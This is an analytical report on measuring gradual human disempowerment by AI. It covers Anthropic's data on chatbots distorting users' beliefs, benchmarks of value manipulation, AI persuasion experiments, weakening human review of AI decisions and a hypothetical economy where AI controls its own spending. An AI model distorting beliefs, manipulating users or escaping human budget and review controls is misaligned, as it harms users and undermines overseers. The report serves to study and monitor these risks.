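| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
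| Belief | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, that the user had acted in a way their own values did not support. These rates are probably minimums, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

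These rates are shares of conversations, and the share of people affected could be much higher or lower. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year. If severe belief distortion occurred in conversations at random, 32% of users would experience it at least once in a year. If it occurred in every conversation a few users had and in no one else's, 0.08% of users would experience it. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show where in this range the share of users falls.

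An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is weaker support than it sounds, because on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". False alarms are also a problem, as they are for detectors of AI text. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe belief distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

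The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of use, so if programmers moved to a separate coding product, the overall rate would rise even if people's conversations stayed the same. Other companies' chatbots may have very different rates because their models and users differ.

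### The rise over time and the users' ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain the whole increase.

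A change in who leaves ratings could still explain a rise in the share of rated conversations with disempowering potential. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 have disempowering potential and 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 800 and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though there are still only 50 such conversations. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A fixed panel of users who share all their conversations would help separate these explanations.

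Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. High ratings therefore don't show that an influence is harmless, because users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to rate a conversation poorly.

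### Testing the assistant instead of the user

Researchers can also test how AI systems behave, which doesn't require access to private conversations. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) sends an assistant 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours. A second model, OpenAI's o3, scores each answer by starting at ten points and deducting points for listed faults.

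| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual preference | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out an error without being asked | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 30.5% |
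| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 37.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 23.3% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. The average of the six scores therefore hides large differences between them. Newer models didn't always do better. On social boundaries, Gemini 2 Flash scored 58.3% and the later Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0%.

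The scores depend on contestable views about what supports human agency, meaning people's ability to shape their own future. For example, an experienced user may prefer getting a quick answer over being asked a clarifying question. The 468 people who rated a sample of the answers agreed with each other only weakly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the average rater's agreement with the others was 0.32, while o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58.

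The published results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't describe the leading assistants of late 2026. The code is public, so anyone could test newer models. They would need to keep o3 as the judge or rescore the old answers with a new one, to avoid mistaking a change of judge for a change in the assistants. Even then, the benchmark would measure only what assistants do in a single reply and wouldn't show how months of use affect people.

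### What counts as an AI companion

Kulveit and colleagues also proposed tracking how common and how deep people's relationships with AI become. Surveys can measure this, but the results depend heavily on the definition of "companion".

Common Sense Media surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions in spring 2025. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters that people can talk to whenever they want, and included general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them that way. By this definition, 72% had tried a companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Only 33% had used one for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversation and role-playing.

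The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, instead asked people what they used AI for. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that a third of a representative sample of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use was with general assistants, so counting only the users of companion apps would miss most of it.

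These surveys measure how common such use is, but not how much people depend on it. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring dependence. About 1 conversation in 150 showed mild attachment to Claude and 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment, such as treating it as a romantic partner. A yearly survey could cover both by asking how often people turn to AI for comfort, whom else they could turn to, and how they would cope if the service closed.

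### AI against expert persuaders

Experiments can measure AI's influence most clearly because researchers control who talks to AI and can compare its influence with that of humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

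In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that usually took about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, and how much larger AI's effect was than that group's.

| Human persuaders | Effect, points | AI's lead, points |
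|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

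Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Nor was any effect on a new donation decision. If a tenth of voters had one such conversation, and nobody argued the other side, the average attitude would be about 0.2 points different by then:

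0.1 × 1.9 ≈ 0.2.

Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the study did not test them. Participants were also paid, and it may be hard to get unpaid voters to spend 14 minutes on a political chat with a stranger. An indicator of AI's political influence would therefore need to combine its persuasiveness with how many people it reaches and how often.

### Influence that people would endorse

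None of these measures reliably separates influence people would endorse from influence they would not. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" hardly affects anyone's interests. Similar essays might all contain the same mistake, or all avoid one. HumanAgencyBench rewards correcting errors but doesn't check whether the user welcomed the correction. Sharma and colleagues build endorsement into their definition and accept that deferring to AI can be harmless, but they can usually see a conflict with someone's values only if the person expresses regret.

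In the persuasion study, researchers checked the persuaders' factual claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. So the size of a change in attitude doesn't show whether someone learned something or was misled.

Future experiments could test endorsement by telling participants which claims were false, showing them the best opposing arguments and asking again. Suppose a conversation with AI raises support for a policy by 12 points, and support drops to 8 points above its starting level after this debriefing. It looks as though a third of the influence failed the test. But the opposing arguments might lower anyone's support. If they lower it by 2 points among people who never talked to the AI, the AI's remaining effect is

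8 − (−2) = 10 points,

so only a sixth of its influence failed.

This would work best for factual claims about a policy, and badly for someone who has spent months building a false picture of the world with a chatbot, since they might dismiss the debriefing as part of a conspiracy. Long use of AI could also change the values people apply when they reflect. Researchers could partly guard against this by recording what people care about, and what evidence would change their minds, before they start using an assistant.

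## Reading the indicators together

No single indicator measures human influence, so anyone watching for its loss has to read several together. The table groups the main ones by what each comes closest to measuring: who does the work (participation), whom the system depends on (dependence), who decides (authority), or how people fare (welfare).

| Indicator | Type | Publisher | Frequency | Delay | Main source of error |
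|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Participation | US Census Bureau | Every two weeks | Weeks | Counts any use, however small |
| AI GDP | Participation | Korinek and McKelvey | Once so far | 5 months | Guesses about markups |
| R&D Automation Index | Participation | Anthropic | Prototype | 1 month | AI rates the work |
| AI's share of web text | Participation | Research teams | Irregular | 2 months | Detector mistakes |
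| AI's share of music plays | Participation | Streaming services | Irregular | Weeks | Fraudulent plays, no outside audit |
| Labour share | Dependence | BLS | Quarterly | 1–2 months | Revisions, and causes other than AI |
| AI's factor share | Dependence | Nobody | – | – | Can fall while AI does more work |
| Share of government revenue from taxing work | Dependence | Nobody regularly | – | – | Income tax also falls on investments |
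| AI's share of major decisions | Authority | Nobody | – | – | What counts as a decision |
| Errors that reviewers catch | Authority | Nobody regularly | – | – | Planted errors may be too easy |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Authority | Blockchain analysts, in part | Irregular | Weeks | Test traffic and self-payments |
| Fully automated moderation decisions | Authority | European Commission | Continuous | Days | Platforms' own reporting |
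| Wealth share of the bottom 90% | Welfare | Federal Reserve | Quarterly | 3 months | Share prices |

Official statistics at least partly cover participation, dependence and welfare, but the only official series on authority covers content moderation in the EU. This gap is serious because people can lose authority while their work, income and wealth stay the same, like the furniture owner who signs the AI's plans without reading them.

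### Two economies with the same AI share

Alder and Birch are invented countries in which AI accounts for 40% of output. In Alder, people set the AI systems' budgets and can reverse their decisions, and ownership of the firms is widely spread. In Birch, the systems control their own spending, few people could replace them, and a few hundred families own almost everything. Birch's government taxes those families and pays everyone else a generous allowance.

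| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | 40% | 40% |
| Firms using AI | 90% | 90% |
| Labour share | 35% | 35% |
| Typical household's spending | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 85% | 15% |
| AI spending outside any budget | 2% | 45% |
| AI's work that people could take back within a month | 60% | 5% |
| Wealth share of the bottom 90% | 60% | 8% |

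The first five rows contain most of the figures that are easy to collect, and they are identical. Even the override rate is the same, because Birch's AI makes more mistakes and its reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

The countries differ in the last four rows. Household spending measures welfare, but it doesn't distinguish the countries because the allowance hides the difference in ownership. People in Birch live as well as people in Alder only while their government keeps paying the allowance.

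Real countries would rarely differ so neatly. A third country, Cedar, might have Alder's wide ownership and Birch's oversight. Its people would get an income from the firms they owned, but not much control if they couldn't direct those firms.

### The trouble with a single index

A composite index would combine each country's indicators into one score. Suppose a country called Cedar starts with moderate scores on three indicators, each running from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more human influence.

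| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ownership | 60 | 75 |
| People's share of culture | 60 | 75 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 60 | 30 |
| **Index with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%** | **60** | **66** |
| **Index with weights of 25%, 25% and 50%** | **60** | **52.5** |

Human influence rises under the first set of weights and falls under the second. With equal weights, the index stays at 60, although reviewers now miss 70% of errors instead of 40%. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, would fall to about 55, because a very low score lowers it more than it lowers an ordinary average. But it still weights the three scores equally, and no data can show whether equal weights are right.

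*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* describes a similar problem in theory. It considers a "dominance order", which ranks situations by how much control a person has without assuming what that person is likely to want. The order leaves many pairs of situations unranked, so it can't supply a single index or a threshold by itself. Indicators also leave some pairs unranked. Alder ranks above Birch under any weights, because it does at least as well on every measure of influence, but Cedar in year 5 can't be ranked against Cedar in year 1 until someone chooses the weights.

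The more indicators a composite score combines, the more easily it can hide a decline in some of them. *AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index for 27 countries that combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 indicators of democratic health. If all 117 counted equally, the AI-specific indicators would make up about a quarter of the score, and high scores for older institutions could mask a sharp decline in the AI-specific ones.

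The AI Dominance Monitor (2026), an anonymous website, labels scores from 61 to 85 "high" and scores from 86 to 100 "critical". It warns that all its scores are AI-generated and unverified. Readers would learn almost nothing from a change from 85 to 86, even though the label would change. Publishing the separate indicators, worst first, would be much more useful, though less convenient for headlines.

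### When firms are judged by the measure

A measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve the number itself, a tendency economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 300 wrong. Ten people review the 2,000 riskiest decisions, spending nearly two and a half minutes on each. Those decisions include 200 of the 300 errors, and the reviewers catch 160.

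A regulator then starts ranking insurers by the share of AI decisions that a person approves. The insurer tells the same ten people to sign off on all 10,000 decisions. That leaves them 29 seconds for each, and they now catch one error in ten.

| | Before the ranking | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that a person approved | 20% | 100% |
| Errors caught per day | 160 | 30 |

A firm could game other measures by splitting a $50,000 purchase into six payments to stay under a $10,000 approval limit, or by appointing committee members who always vote as the AI advises.

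Regulators could make catch rates harder to fake by having outside auditors plant errors without notice. A restoration drill is also difficult to fake, since staff have to process real claims without the AI. But the tests must be mandatory for every firm. Otherwise, a firm that tests itself honestly may have to publish a poor catch rate while a careless competitor publishes nothing.

### Which indicators would move first

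According to Soto and colleagues, a technology like AI usually affects the economy in stages. Its capabilities improve and its costs fall, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change later. Authority probably changes before employment does, because a firm can stop reading its AI's recommendations long before it dismisses the people who used to read them. If so, catch rates would fall before the labour share, though nobody has the data to check.

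*AI amplified democratic backsliding* argues that existing indices of democracy capture only threats that have already materialised. It recommends small early triggers because this transition may be harder to reverse than earlier ones, but watching for small signs produces more false alarms.

The labour share shows how large a change has to be. BLS revised its figure for the first quarter of 2026 by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose each quarterly figure has a standard error of 0.3 points. The difference between two quarters then has a standard error of

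0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42 points,

so a change needs to exceed about 0.8 points before error becomes an unlikely explanation. If the labour share were falling by half a point a year, that would take about 20 months.

*Tracking the economic singularity*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched in June 2026, uses a fixed rule to distinguish unusual changes from normal variation. It tracks 12 indicators that should rise if AI is causing explosive economic growth. For each one, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, simulate how the indicator might have moved if the trend had stopped in 2010, and compare the simulations with what happened. A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence.

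An early version rated two indicators as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral, and the researchers saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff in growth. One of the strong ratings was for capital's share of income, which had continued its old upward trend. The rule deliberately treats a persistent trend as evidence, so a strong rating doesn't necessarily mean anything new has happened.

Some strong ratings would also appear by chance. If the 12 indicators were independent and none had really changed, the chance of at least one strong rating would be

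1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%,

and the chance of two or more about 12%. Economic indicators tend to move together, which makes the true odds harder to calculate.

### Whether a warning could come in time

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Alder, for example, could have plenty of influence today and still be at high risk if its experts were about to retire and nobody was training to replace them.

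Suppose people in a country can take back half of AI's essential work today, and recovery becomes impractical once they can take back only a quarter. If it takes two years to distinguish the decline from noise in the data, one year for the government to act, and three years to train people, the country needs six years between the start of the decline and that point.

| Yearly loss of capacity | Years until it halves | Warning |
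|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 17 years to spare |
| 8% | 8 | 2 years to spare |
| 15% | 4 | 2 years late |

These rates come from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a simulation that estimates years to irreversibility. It assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year and also tests rates from 3% to 15%. The evidence for 8% is thin. One study the paper cites in support found skill losses of 10–15% a month, and the lower rate would compound to about 72% a year. The simulation's dates therefore depend heavily on its assumptions and can't serve as forecasts. A yearly drill that measured how much work people could take back from AI would be a better basis for a deadline.

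### Fixed thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They point out that no single step in gradual disempowerment looks catastrophic. A threshold agreed in advance stops people from treating each year's slightly worse figure as the new normal, and it obliges someone to respond.

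Choosing a warning threshold is difficult, and Kulveit and colleagues leave thresholds and tipping points as open questions. If a government picked 50% as the limit for AI's share of major decisions, firms might treat 49% as safe, although nobody knows whether the danger begins at 20% or 80%. A change in definition could also push an indicator past its threshold. The Census Bureau's measure of AI use rose by 7 points when the bureau reworded its question.

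Thresholds are easier to defend when they follow from a practical need. If claimants can wait one month for a benefits decision, the benefits office should be able to resume human decisions within a month. In a committee, the voting rule determines when people can no longer decide without AI. For indicators with no such limit, such as the labour share, crossing a threshold should start an investigation but shouldn't be treated as proof that recovery has become impossible.

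### When income becomes political influence

Kulveit and colleagues also ask for early warnings that people's loss of influence in one system is speeding up their loss in another. For example, AI companies could use their income to win laws that help them earn more. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* argues that this doesn't require AI lobbyists, because people are already trading economic interest in AI for political influence.

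Lobbying disclosures show part of the money spent on political influence. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the three companies each set a quarterly record for lobbying spending between July and September 2026. Their filings add up to $5.79m, while a watchdog group put the total at about $7.5m. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting rules, so even this simple indicator needs a common definition. Using a wider definition, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130m from AI-related work in 2025.

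Election spending was larger than the three companies' lobbying, but the donors disagreed about regulation. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent over $63m in the 2026 midterms on candidates who favoured stricter regulation of AI, and Leading the Future spent at least $54m to support a lighter approach. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80m raised by Public First Action, and that Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

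Adding the two sums together would treat opposing campaigns as a single push for influence. The total does show, however, the extent to which technology industry money funded both sides of the argument.

Counting election victories doesn't reliably measure influence either. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a primary there even though Public First spent more supporting him ($15m) than its rival spent opposing him ($8m). Declared lobbying spending doesn't show that any public decision changed either, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

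To measure feedback, researchers would need two quantities: how much of each extra dollar of income goes into politics, and how much extra income each political dollar brings back. Multiplying them gives the loop gain. Suppose companies spend a tenth of a cent of each extra dollar on politics, and each political dollar earns them $200. The gain is

0.001 × 200 = 0.2,

and an extra $1 of income eventually grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or $1.25. If each political dollar earned $1,200, the gain would be 1.2 and every round would be larger than the last. Feedback can thus be strong even when political spending is a tiny share of income.

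Disclosures help with the first quantity but not the second. Researchers could start with individual bills, such as one on Anthropic's lobbying list that would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. For each bill, they would record what each company asked for, how the text changed and what the change was worth. A lobbying report's list of topics isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a provision.

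The indicators should also track public resistance to AI's growing influence. In the NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and several candidates who wanted stricter oversight won important races. This is some evidence for Jedlička's point that people notice what is happening and push back.

### The trackers that exist

*Tracking AI Influence* is the dashboard that most directly addresses gradual disempowerment. Its front page has space for three key indicators and a news feed, and it is meant to collect metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. That aim is slightly too narrow. AI does as much of the work in Alder as in Birch, so the dashboard would also need to show whether people could overrule the AI.

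Soto and colleagues' guide, published by the Federal Reserve in July 2026, is the best starting point for economic data. It explains the weaknesses of each series and provides a file of public figures. It also lists signs that would suggest AI's effects are spreading, such as a lasting change in employment among exposed groups or a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure. In July, the evidence still fitted a building boom better than broad displacement of workers. Some of the series will become less reliable. For example, technology companies increasingly lease data centres, so their capital spending may understate how much capacity they use.

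Several newer trackers follow jobs and AI use:

- **Stanford.** The growth tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, still showed no decisive evidence in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update of 1 July 2026. A companion dashboard, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), uses a partnership with the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and exposure to AI.
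- **Harvard.** In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it for only 5.3% of all working hours, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The second figure is much the better guide to participation.
- **California.** A monthly tracker uses the state's unemployment records. CBS News' *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* reports no statewide rise in claims from highly exposed occupations, but a sustained rise in the San Francisco Bay Area. The steady state total had hidden a local change.
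- **Maryland.** A quarterly dashboard launched in November 2026 mixes current data with forecasts. One, reported in CoastTV's *Maryland launches public AI dashboard to track growing impact on state's economy*, is that the state could lose 7.2% of its jobs to AI. Readers could easily mistake such a forecast for a measurement.

Alder and Birch differ in ownership and in who can check, limit or reverse what AI does. None of the government or university trackers could show these differences, because they cover growth, jobs and use.

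### Who could compel the missing data

Most of the missing figures depend on records that companies already hold or tests they could run.

| Missing data | Who could supply them | Who could require them |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions | Large companies | Statistics offices and securities regulators |
| Catch rates and restoration drills | Banks, insurers and hospitals | The regulators of each industry |
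| AI spending by approval level | Banks and card networks | Financial regulators |
| Views of machine-made content | Large online platforms | The European Commission |
| Signs of dependence in conversations | AI companies | Consumer-protection agencies |

Some of these bodies would need new legal powers, but there are precedents. Securities law already requires listed US companies to file the quarterly reports that Soto and colleagues use to track investment. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil demands for information about safety incidents and privacy policies. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports for a general study, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

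The cheapest way to improve the data on decisions would be for the Census Bureau to add a few questions about who approves large decisions to its economic census, which US law requires businesses to answer. Its current AI questions are in a voluntary survey that few firms answer, so coverage would be much better. The economic census runs only every five years, which is too rare to give early warning, but a smaller compulsory survey could fill the years between.

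Conversations with chatbots are the hardest case, because a government that collected them to protect people's influence would gain a great deal of power over those people. An agency could instead require AI companies to let independent auditors measure how much people depend on chatbots. The auditors would work on the companies' own computers and publish only the totals.
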